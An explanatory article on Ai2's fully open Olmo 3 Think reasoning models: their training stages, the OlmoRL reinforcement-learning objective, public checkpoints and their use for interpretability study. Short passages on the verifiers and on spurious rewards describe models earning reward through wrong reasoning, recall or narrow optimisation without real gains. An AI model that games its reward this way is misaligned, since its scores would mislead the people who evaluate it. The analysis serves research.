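# Fully open reasoning models and their reinforcement-learning checkpoints as material for mechanistic study

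## How reasoning models are trained and what a fully open release contains

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Developers make one by taking a network that has learned to continue text and training it further on long worked solutions, problems with checkable answers, or both. Most developers publish little about this training. A few groups publish nearly the whole record, including the training text, the code that graded the model's answers, and copies of the network saved during training. The chief example is Olmo 3 Think, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Such a record matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, because it lets researchers study how a model developed during training as well as the finished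 model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses a riddle to illustrate the thinking trace, or chain of thought, that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The riddle describes something that looks dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. An ordinary model answered "sugar cube" at once and then justified every line. A reasoning model went through the clues first, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. In its trace, the model wrote that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", then dropped both for the coffee bean in the next sentence. The trace is not a transcript of the computation, so a reader cannot be sure what drove the answer, which is one reason to look inside the network.

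### The stages of training

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and changes the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the next token a little better. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

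Midtraining briefly continues the same training on selected text rich in mathematics, code and reasoning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining at 90% or more of the computation and midtraining at 5 to 10% for OLMo 2, Ai2's previous generation. Ai2 used midtraining partly to improve the model's weak mathematics with synthetic problems. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a midtraining mix that deliberately includes instructions and thinking traces. This matters for studying where reasoning comes from, because the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on worked reasoning before the stages whose main purpose is to teach it.

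Those later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, which for a reasoning model include long thinking traces. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Nathan Lambert of the Olmo team writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) that the team's intuition is that the model learns more from the gap between the two responses than from the quality of the better one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually the last stage, rewards the model when a program confirms its answer.

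### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

SFT and DPO train the model on responses supplied to it, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own and the developer supplies only the problems and a way to grade the responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a widely copied version. For each question, the current model samples 16 complete responses, called rollouts. A verifier, in this case an ordinary program, assigns each rollout a reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running submitted code against test cases. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for that question and makes above-average rollouts a little more likely and below-average ones a little less likely. As safeguards, it caps how much any single update can count and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The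 cycle then repeats with new rollouts.

Suppose four of the 16 rollouts are right. The update makes those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no rollout beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model already solves some of the time, but not every time.

DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to a base model, with no SFT or DPO first, a set-up that researchers now call RL-Zero. It rewarded correct answers and correctly formatted responses, but did not grade the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew longer, and at one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when reviewing its work. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and takes it as a sign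 that the model developed new strategies on its own.

That reading goes further than the evidence supports. The curves measure only outputs, and DeepSeek withheld the data that would show how much text of this kind the base model was trained on. DeepSeek itself attributes one jump, in both accuracy and response length at step 8,200, to its doubling of the maximum response length at that step. A researcher who had the saved models but not the training log could easily have mistaken that jump for the emergence of a new mechanism.

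### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can examine only as much of this history as the developer releases. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may contain several models, filters and unseen instructions, so an observer cannot attribute the behaviour to any one network. The procedure can also change without notice. They cite a test of whether a number is prime, on which scores shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023.

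An open-weight model removes both problems, because anyone can download its final weights, run the same fixed network repeatedly and read its internal states. The developer mostly withholds the training data and the intermediate versions. Michaelov and colleagues say that the final weights alone are sometimes enough for mechanistic research. They are enough to study how a finished network adds two numbers, but studying why it came to add them that way may also require the training data, the intermediate versions, and ideally several training runs that differ only in their random seed.

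In the strict sense, a fully open model comes with its training data, code, recipes and intermediate checkpoints as well as its final weights. Definitions of openness vary, however. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the complete data, as *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out, so a model can meet that definition even if nobody can search its training data. The same paper lists Ai2's Tülu 3 as fully open, but Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe applied to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Tülu 3 is not fully open in the strict sense because most of Meta's earlier work on the model is not public, although all of Ai2's is.

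### What a series of checkpoints adds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Stage checkpoints are saved at the end of a training stage, such as SFT, and within-stage checkpoints are saved partway through one. The final model is the last checkpoint, and it can show that a mechanism exists. Earlier checkpoints can show when the mechanism appeared, whether it grew slowly or abruptly, and whether the behaviour it supposedly explains changed at the same time.

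*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do better on questions whose key terms occur often in the training text. In models with 2.8 billion or more parameters (weights), this correlation appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models largely lacked it throughout. The final weights of a large model would have shown the correlation but not when it appeared, so intermediate checkpoints were needed to find the timing.

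They also retrained models with most masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones for the last 7% or 21% of training, and measured gender bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. This is stronger evidence of the data's effect than any comparison of finished models, because the retrained copy and the original share everything up to the point where the data changed. However, checkpoints can only show that a change happened between two saves, and wide gaps between saves can make a gradual change look sudden.

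### Tools for looking inside

Weights stay fixed while a model runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input, layer by layer and token by token. At each token, a layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that corresponds to a recognizable property of the input or the computation. If activations move along one direction whenever the model is about to abandon an approach in its reasoning trace, that direction is a candidate "backtracking" feature.

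Single units seldom match single properties, so researchers need a way to find the directions that do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, but the label is a guess and needs testing.

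To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether the answer just written is correct, and fits a simple classifier to predict it from a weighted sum of the model's activations. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which probes found correctness information in specific layers, closely related to when the model reflects on its work. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

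Researchers test whether a model's internals cause its behaviour by changing them. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they can run a model on "3 + 4" and then on "3 + 5", copying the activations at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from 8 to 7, that location carries the number the model adds. Researchers can also copy activations from a model after reinforcement learning into the same model before it, which tests whether the changed internals cause the changed behaviour. In a related method, steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations and observe what the model writes.

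### Counting successes with pass@k

Claims about what training added to a model often turn on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first in 20% of samples and the second in 5%. Reinforcement learning makes the model more dependable but narrower, so that it solves the first in 90% of samples and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate (pass@1) is 45%, against 12.5% for the base model. With 64 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 96% chance of solving the second, for an average of about 98%. The trained model averages only 50% because it still never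 solves the second problem.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is central to a real dispute. Hu and colleagues report one finding that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions at large k, which suggests that the training mostly brings out abilities already present. They also report work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model, and a proposed reconciliation in which reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only if earlier training has supplied the basic skills. Pass@k alone is not enough evidence for either side, because it counts final answers and so, at large k, also credits lucky guesses reached by bad reasoning.

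### From Pythia to Olmo 3

Pythia, a project led by the non-profit group EleutherAI, made checkpoints into a research tool. The suite contains 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 public checkpoints: one before training starts, ten in the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps. All the models of one data version were trained on the same text in the same order, and a script reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. A researcher can therefore link any checkpoint to all the data the model had been trained on by then. But the suite contains only base models, so it has no checkpoints from SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

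Post-training remained closed for longer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues noted in *Tülu 3* (November 2024) that none of the top 50 models on a popular public leaderboard had released its post-training data. They published theirs, together with the code and a checkpoint after each stage, and they gave RLVR its name. The three stage checkpoints reveal a drop in performance that the last one alone would not show. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest Tülu 3 model scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. In *OLMo 2*, Walsh and colleagues then added the open base models that Tülu 3 lacked, applying its recipe to models of their own with public pretraining data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

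None of these models was a reasoning model in the sense of DeepSeek-R1. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement of 20 November 2025 introduced one and promised the entire "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency behind the models. The base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, branch into Think, which writes thinking traces, and Instruct, which answers directly. The smaller one also has an RL-Zero branch with its own series of checkpoints. In Interconnects, one of the makers of the larger Think model calls it the first fully open reasoning model of 32 billion parameters or more.

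The release lets researchers test two questions that they could previously only debate. One is when the mechanisms of reasoning arise during training. The evidence that Hu and colleagues collect is mixed. Some studies find directions for backtracking already in base models, which suggests that post-training may only teach the model when to use them. Another finds that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) creates many new attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) for reasoning, while reinforcement learning activates far fewer.

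A public training record can also provide information that is missing from the final weights, such as whether the midtraining data contained the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues note that if it did, reinforcement learning with spurious rewards can raise the model's score as much as real rewards do. Without access to that data, a researcher who finds a mechanism in the model may be unable to tell whether the mechanism solves the problems or recalls the answers.

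## The training path of Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

Olmo 3 Think is trained in six stages. The first three produce the base model, and the last three turn it into a reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues published the dataset for every stage. They developed the recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters (7B) and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version (32B), so the sizes below are for the 7B model.

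| Stage | Public dataset | Size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion tokens | web pages, scientific PDFs, code |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens | selected web text, synthetic mathematics, code, thinking traces |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens | long PDFs, more midtraining data |
| SFT | Dolci Think SFT | 2,268,468 examples | prompts with full thinking traces |
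| DPO | Dolci Think DPO | 200,000 pairs | a stronger and a weaker response to each prompt |
| RLVR | Dolci Think RL | 104,869 prompts | tasks with a way to score the response |

### Building the base model

Pretraining uses far more data than all the later stages combined. Ai2 drew the 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens from a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion. Web pages make up 76% of the mix, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%, and most of the rest is mathematical text. The 7B model trained on all 5.93 trillion tokens, while the 32B model stopped at 5.5 trillion. Ai2 saved question-and-answer sets and chat examples for later, partly because small amounts of such data can change benchmark scores a lot and hide the effect of other sources. The web pages date from as late as December 2024, so they probably contain some model-written reasoning, though Ai2 did not add it deliberately.

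Midtraining is less than 2% of the size of pretraining, but about 19% of its tokens are synthetic mathematics, 20% are code and 8% are thinking traces. For one set of traces, Ai2 chose seven skills for the model to practise, including evaluation and backtracking, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write traces for tasks that use those skills, such as debugging a program. Finding a backtracking feature in the Olmo 3 base model therefore would not show that such features arise from ordinary web text, because Ai2 trained the model on examples of backtracking.

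Midtraining raised the 7B model's score on Ai2's composite of mathematics benchmarks for base models from 23.5 to 59.8. When Ai2 removed the thinking traces and instruction data from an earlier version of the midtraining mix, the mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1. In another trial, it left out mathematics, code and thinking traces and added more web text, questions and instructions. That mix scored 27.5, against 57.3 for the final mix. The traces seem to have helped, but the mathematics and code data probably accounted for most of the gain. Neither trial isolates the effect of the traces, because each also removed other data.

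Long-context extension increases the model's context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The model needs a longer window because its later thinking traces can run to 32,000 tokens. About a third of the data comes from long documents and the rest repeats the midtraining mix, so the model trains on worked reasoning again. Its mathematics composite score slipped to 54.4 during this stage.

### Imitating other models' reasoning

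In the SFT stage, the base model learned to write full thinking traces by imitating those of other models. About 38% of the 2.27 million examples are mathematics and about 30% are code. The largest source contains 752,997 mathematics examples but only around 50,000 different problems, because Ai2 kept up to 16 worked answers to each. The model was trained on the whole set twice.

QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated most of the traces for mathematics, code and precise instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces for chat, safety and some smaller categories. Ai2 then removed traces that were incomplete or repetitive, code that failed its test cases, and responses that mentioned other model developers.

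SFT is also the first stage with chat formatting. Ai2 had tried adding the special markers that open and close each conversation turn during midtraining, but the model began to write them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. Ai2 therefore kept the markers out until SFT. If a researcher runs the same chat-formatted prompt through the base and SFT models, some of the difference in activations will be unrelated to reasoning, because only the SFT model was trained on the markers.

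### Learning from the gap between two answers

By the end of SFT, further imitation lowered the model's benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of the 7B SFT model, which averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks, and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B, another Alibaba model. Its average fell to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The team then paired the same kind of response with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far smaller model that averaged 35.1, and used DPO to train the Olmo model to prefer the Qwen3 32B response. This raised the average to 72.9.

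The method is called delta learning. The gap between two responses could teach the model more than the better response alone, because SFT trains the model to imitate everything in the better response, including habits that may be worse than its own, while DPO trains it towards whatever distinguishes that response from the other. The two Qwen3 models probably share much of their style, so the style largely cancels out, leaving the difference in reasoning quality. Ai2 did not test this explanation. It conjectures that the SFT run failed because the Qwen3 responses were weaker than the traces the model had already learned from.

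Fewer than one in ten of the 200,000 DPO prompts come from mathematics sources, yet the 7B model's scores on both AIME exams rose by about five points in this stage. This gain is easier to explain if the preference pairs changed how the model reasons in general than if they taught it new mathematics. Ai2 also found that pass@k was higher after DPO, which is relevant to the dispute over whether post-training adds ability.

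### What earns a reward

The reinforcement-learning set contains 30,186 prompts each for mathematics and instruction following, 23,110 for code and 21,387 for general chat. For the 7B model, Ai2 sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting checkpoint and removed any prompt with more than five correct responses (a pass rate above 62.5%). Ai2 reused this filtered set for the 32B model because time and computing power were short, so the larger model's prompts match the abilities of the 7B model.

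Each domain has its own verifier:

- For mathematics, a program puts the model's answer into a standard form and compares it with the known answer using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
- For code, a program runs the response against test cases. Ai2 tried rewarding the share of tests passed and also tried a stricter rule that gives 1 only if every test passes.
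- For instruction following, a set of functions checks the constraints in the prompt, and the response earns 1 only if it meets all of them.
- For chat, a language model reads the response and gives it a score between 0 and 1, with a reference answer to compare against where one exists.

The chat judge is Qwen3 32B with its thinking mode off. Its judgment determines the reward for a fifth of the prompts, so "verifiable" describes them only loosely. The mathematics verifier compares only answers, so a rollout that reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

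Ai2 mixed the four domains because a model trained on only one can get better at earning its reward and worse at other things. In one trial with instruction-following data alone, the model followed instructions better but did worse on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality, whereas the full mix preserved chat quality. In each domain Ai2 compared, the mixed run earned lower rewards than a run on that domain alone but did at least as well on the benchmarks, so a rising reward curve is weak evidence that an ability is growing.

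### The OlmoRL objective, term by term

OlmoRL is Ai2's version of DeepSeek's group-based procedure. For each group of rollouts, it changes the weights so as to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = (1 / Σᵢ|yᵢ|) × Σᵢ Σₜ min(wᵢₜ, ρ) × min(rᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × Aᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights being trained and θ_old for the weights that produced the rollouts. The i-th rollout is yᵢ, its length in tokens is |yᵢ|, and t indexes its tokens.

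Aᵢ is the advantage, the reward of rollout i minus the average reward of its group. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so when the answer is correct, the wrong steps in the thinking trace get credit along with the steps that worked.

The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability of a token under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. It is above 1 if training has made the token more likely. Training therefore raises J by making tokens from above-average rollouts more likely and the others less likely.

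The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high. If ε_high were 0.3, then once a token in a good rollout became 1.3 times as likely as before, raising its probability further would not increase J, and the token would stop contributing to the update. Similarly, lowering the probability of a token in a bad rollout adds nothing to J once the ratio reaches the lower limit. Ai2 set ε_high slightly above ε_low to allow larger increases in probability.

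The weight wᵢₜ corrects for a mismatch in token probabilities between two programs. Ai2 generates rollouts with vLLM, which is built for speed, and updates the model with separate training code. The two compute slightly different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. wᵢₜ is the training code's probability for the token divided by vLLM's, so if vLLM gives a token 0.50 and the training code gives it 0.45, the token gets a weight of 0.9. The cap ρ limits this weight so that a token can't dominate the update when the two probabilities differ greatly.

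The fraction at the front divides by the total number of tokens in the group. If the algorithm instead averaged within each rollout first, each token in a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens would receive a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 2,000, so the model might learn to ramble.

DeepSeek's version also penalized drift from a reference copy of the model. Ai2 removed that penalty to let the weights change more freely, and reports no loss of stability.

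Ai2 trained the released 7B model on an earlier version of its software, which lacked the correction wᵢₜ in this formula. That run took about 15 days. The team later repeated it on the newer software in six days and got similar performance.

### The advantage worked by hand

If two rollouts in a group of eight on a mathematics problem are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the average is 0.25. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages sum to zero over the group.

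If all eight are correct, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the group adds nothing to J but still takes up room in the batch. As the model improves, more groups become all-correct, which would leave fewer useful rollouts per update. Ai2 therefore drops these groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full.

OlmoRL builds on GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

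| Correct out of eight | Advantage, right / wrong | Standard deviation | After division, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 |

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation doubles them when half of the eight rollouts are correct, but triples them when one or seven are. This would give extra influence over the weights to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, so Ai2 left the division out.

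Dropping groups also makes the run harder to study afterwards, because whether a prompt is kept depends on how the model happened to answer it at that point in training. The public dataset lists all 104,869 candidates, but researchers can't determine from it which ones changed the weights at a given step. For Pythia, by contrast, a script reconstructs every batch.

### How much each stage added

Ai2 tested the 7B model after each post-training stage. Each score is the mean of three evaluation runs.

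| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

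Reinforcement learning did little to improve competition mathematics scores. The AIME 2025 score rose by 1.9 points, but the AIME 2024 score fell by 3.0. The model's average over the two years was 63.6 after SFT, 68.7 after DPO and 68.1 after reinforcement learning. The OMEGA score rose by 4.5 points, but about half of the mathematics prompts came from OMEGA's own training set.

Instruction following, by contrast, improved. The model's IFEval score rose by 12.3 points, while repeated evaluations of the same model typically differ by less than one. Some of this gain comes from practice, because the training prompts used the kind of constraints that IFEval tests. But the model also gained 13.3 points on IFBench, which tests constraints that Ai2 kept out of training.

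An ablation separates the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning more cleanly. Ai2 trained the same 7B SFT model with DPO alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with both in sequence. The runs that included reinforcement learning used 1,000 steps of it. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
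| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, slightly less than the sum. Ai2 evaluated each model only once, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful. The AIME 2025 column is the most interesting for mechanistic work because DPO and reinforcement learning, two quite different kinds of training, took the same SFT model to almost the same score (62.7 and 62.4). Comparing the two models' activations might show whether both methods changed the same things inside the network, which benchmarks cannot show.

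The measured gains from reinforcement learning on the 32B model depend heavily on when the run stops, and the first 750 steps understate what the recipe can do for mathematics. The model's AIME 2025 score was 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, when Ai2 released it as Olmo 3 Think. In a later update to its announcement, Ai2 reports that it resumed the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with further passes over the same prompts. At 2,300 steps, the model scored 78.1 and was released as Olmo 3.1 Think. Between these two releases, its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell by five points. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing power and notes that performance "had not yet fully saturated".

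Even so, the model scored 70.7 before reinforcement learning began and 78.1 at the end. Earlier training produced larger gains. On the MATH benchmark, the 7B base model scored 40 and the SFT model scored 94.4. Ai2 tested base models under different conditions, so part of that gap reflects the test format and the SFT model's much longer answers, but no later stage produced a gain close to that size.

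The reinforcement-learning checkpoints alone therefore cannot show where Olmo's mathematical skill arose, because most of the mechanisms behind it are probably already present in the first checkpoint. Tracing such a mechanism to midtraining, imitated traces or the preference pairs requires checkpoints from those stages too. Instruction following is a better subject to study with the reinforcement-learning checkpoints, because much of the change in behaviour happens during reinforcement learning.

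### Which checkpoints, logs and rollouts are public

Ai2 hosts the models on Hugging Face, in a separate repository for each post-training stage. The *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO*, for example, links the 7B DPO model to its dataset and to the SFT model it started from. These linked repositories are enough to compare the stages.

Checkpoints from within each stage are stored in the repositories as named revisions. For the base model, Ai2 promises all checkpoints and the code in its *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*. Ai2 labels these checkpoints by stage and step. For example, "stage1-step10000" is a pretraining checkpoint. Names beginning with "stage2" mark midtraining, and those beginning with "stage3" mark long-context extension.

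The reinforcement-learning checkpoints follow a similar naming rule. The instructions for Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Think* give post-training revisions names of the form "step_XXXX", such as "step_1375", so checkpoints from partway through post-training exist for the 7B model. The instructions don't include the interval between checkpoints, but a short command lists all the revisions, which is useful to check before planning a study.

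The Olmo 3 technical report links to training logs for the base, Think and Instruct models at both sizes. Ai2's page for the 32B DPO model still lists the logs as "coming soon", but that page is probably out of date.

The report's list of released material also doesn't include the optimizer state or the rollouts, the responses that the model produced during reinforcement learning. The optimizer state consists of the running averages of past updates that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. Without it, a researcher can restart training from a checkpoint, but the first updates will differ from Ai2's. Anyone can sample new responses from a saved checkpoint and score them with the public code. These will resemble the original rollouts but won't be the ones used to update the weights.

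*OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* provides 20 checkpoints from an outside group's reproduction of the 7B SFT stage. The group saved them at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and then at widening intervals, because the model changes most at the start. It compared the result with Ai2's SFT model by having a language model judge both on chat benchmarks. The series is useful, but because it comes from a separate run, a feature that appears at step 1,000 may have appeared earlier or later in Ai2's run.

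*Olmo 3.1 7B Think* was also made outside Ai2, despite its name. It continues the released 7B model for 1,850 more steps of reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Its makers report better instruction following and safety, but their page is inconsistent about reasoning, which it describes as improved in one place and as having "held steady" in another. If reasoning did hold steady, that would fit the small gains in mathematics in Ai2's own 7B run.

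### Where the trail breaks

Olmo's data are public, but much of the reasoning in them came from models whose training data are not. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek released those of DeepSeek-R1, but neither company released the training data. A researcher might trace one of Olmo's habits, such as checking a result by a second method, to a group of SFT examples, but no public record explains why QwQ-32B generated them that way. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what Olmo learns by imitation during SFT may have originated in another company's reinforcement learning. The problem extends beyond SFT. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated part of the midtraining data, two Qwen3 models generated the DPO pairs, and one of those two is also the judge for the chat rollouts.

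Merging also interrupts the training path, because Ai2 sometimes averages the weights of several checkpoints and continues from the average. The final Think SFT model is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. For the 32B base model, Ai2 averaged two midtraining runs with different random seeds, and later averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-context extension stage.

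The merged 32B midtraining model is an average of two checkpoints, and no training step leads from either one to it. If a weight is 0.2 in one checkpoint and 0.6 in the other, an equal average sets it to 0.4, even if the weight never had that value in either run. Merging also changes the model's behaviour. The merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher than the two checkpoints on the mathematics composite, without further training. If a feature seems to strengthen suddenly at the end of a stage, averaging may therefore be the cause. The 7B base model is the better choice for studying a continuous path through midtraining, because it was midtrained in a single run without merging, which had not helped in early trials.

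A third difficulty is that nobody can replay the reinforcement learning run exactly. One group of machines generates rollouts while another updates the weights, and neither waits for the other. When new weights are ready, the generating machines load them immediately, even in the middle of a response, so a single thinking trace can begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one. The machines also keep the activations already stored for the earlier part of the trace, so the later tokens depend on both old and new computations. No saved checkpoint would reproduce the activations behind such a rollout.

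Ai2 accepted this because it makes generation, the slow part, up to four times faster. For the 32B model, generation took about five times as much computing power as the weight updates. The released 7B model predates the mid-response updates, so its training history is somewhat simpler. But its rollouts still came from separate machines, and Ai2's list of released material includes neither those rollouts nor the optimizer states. A rerun can therefore follow the same recipe but will not pass through the same weights.

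## Reinforcement learning directly from the base model

Olmo 3 Think is trained to imitate other companies' models before reinforcement learning, so if it later backtracks or checks its work, it is hard to tell whether the behavior came from reinforcement learning or from the imitated traces. Ai2 also trained a simpler branch, RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, without SFT or DPO. Most earlier experiments of this kind started from open-weight models whose developers kept the pretraining data private. This became a serious problem when some of those models improved even with random rewards.

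### Five runs from one base model

RL-Zero has separate models for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and a fifth for a mix of all four. The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists each with its public dataset and shows that only the mathematics and code models have updated 3.1 versions. Further down, the card names the code dataset as the training data for this mathematics model, which is probably a copying error.

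The mathematics dataset in the Dolci RL-Zero collection contains 13,314 problems. Ai2 drew them from four public datasets, removing duplicates and non-English problems from one and keeping one problem from each group of similar problems in the other three. It then had the base model attempt every problem eight times and dropped those the model solved every time. Ai2 sampled the prompts for the other domains from the Think model's reinforcement-learning set.

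Each training step uses 256 rollouts, eight for each of 32 problems. Ai2 lists 2,000 steps for RL-Zero, but the main version in the *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* repository comes from step 3,000, so anyone comparing the models should check the step numbers first.

This is a cleaner experiment than the Think run because any difference between the base and final weights comes only from the problems, the rewards and the model's own rollouts. If a feature strengthens in the mathematics run, SFT examples from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 can't have caused it. The five runs also share a starting point, so a researcher can check whether a change occurs in all of them or only in one domain. The chat and mixed runs are less clean because their chat prompts come from a set in which another language model scores the responses.

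### Scores, lengths and a change of settings

The mathematics model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams rose steeply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. The 3.1 version levelled off at about 50% with one attempt per problem. Ai2 compares its run with DAPO, an earlier public recipe that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, and reports that its much smaller model started and finished with similar scores in about a tenth of the steps.

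Pass@32 rose as well. Ai2 concludes that reinforcement learning pushed the model "beyond its initial capabilities", but the rise in pass@32 alone does not show this. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of samples has only a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 97%, so pass@32 rises sharply even though the base model could already solve the problem.

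The 3.0 and 3.1 mathematics models show how much the training settings matter. In the first run, Ai2 capped responses at 12,000 tokens and excluded any rollout that hit the cap from the update. For 3.1, it raised the cap to 16,000 and included the cut-off rollouts. The new run improved more slowly at first but ended up performing better. Excluding cut-off rollouts had made training less stable by causing the batch size to vary, and had let responses grow longer because nothing penalized excessive length. A researcher who finds different length-related features in the two models should check whether these settings explain the difference before looking for a deeper cause.

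In the mixed run, rewards rose in every domain but less than in the single-domain runs, as they did for Think.

### When random rewards raise the score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for 300 steps with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark.

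| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned at random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. Someone who had run only the first experiment would probably have credited its whole gain to the correct rewards.

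Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is one possible cause. A base model may have memorized the answers to many test problems but recall them only some of the time. Reinforcement learning could then make recall more consistent, raising the score even if the model reasoned no better. A random reward may be enough, because it only has to strengthen something the model already does. Correct rewards would strengthen recall too, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning from a properly rewarded run could also come from recall.

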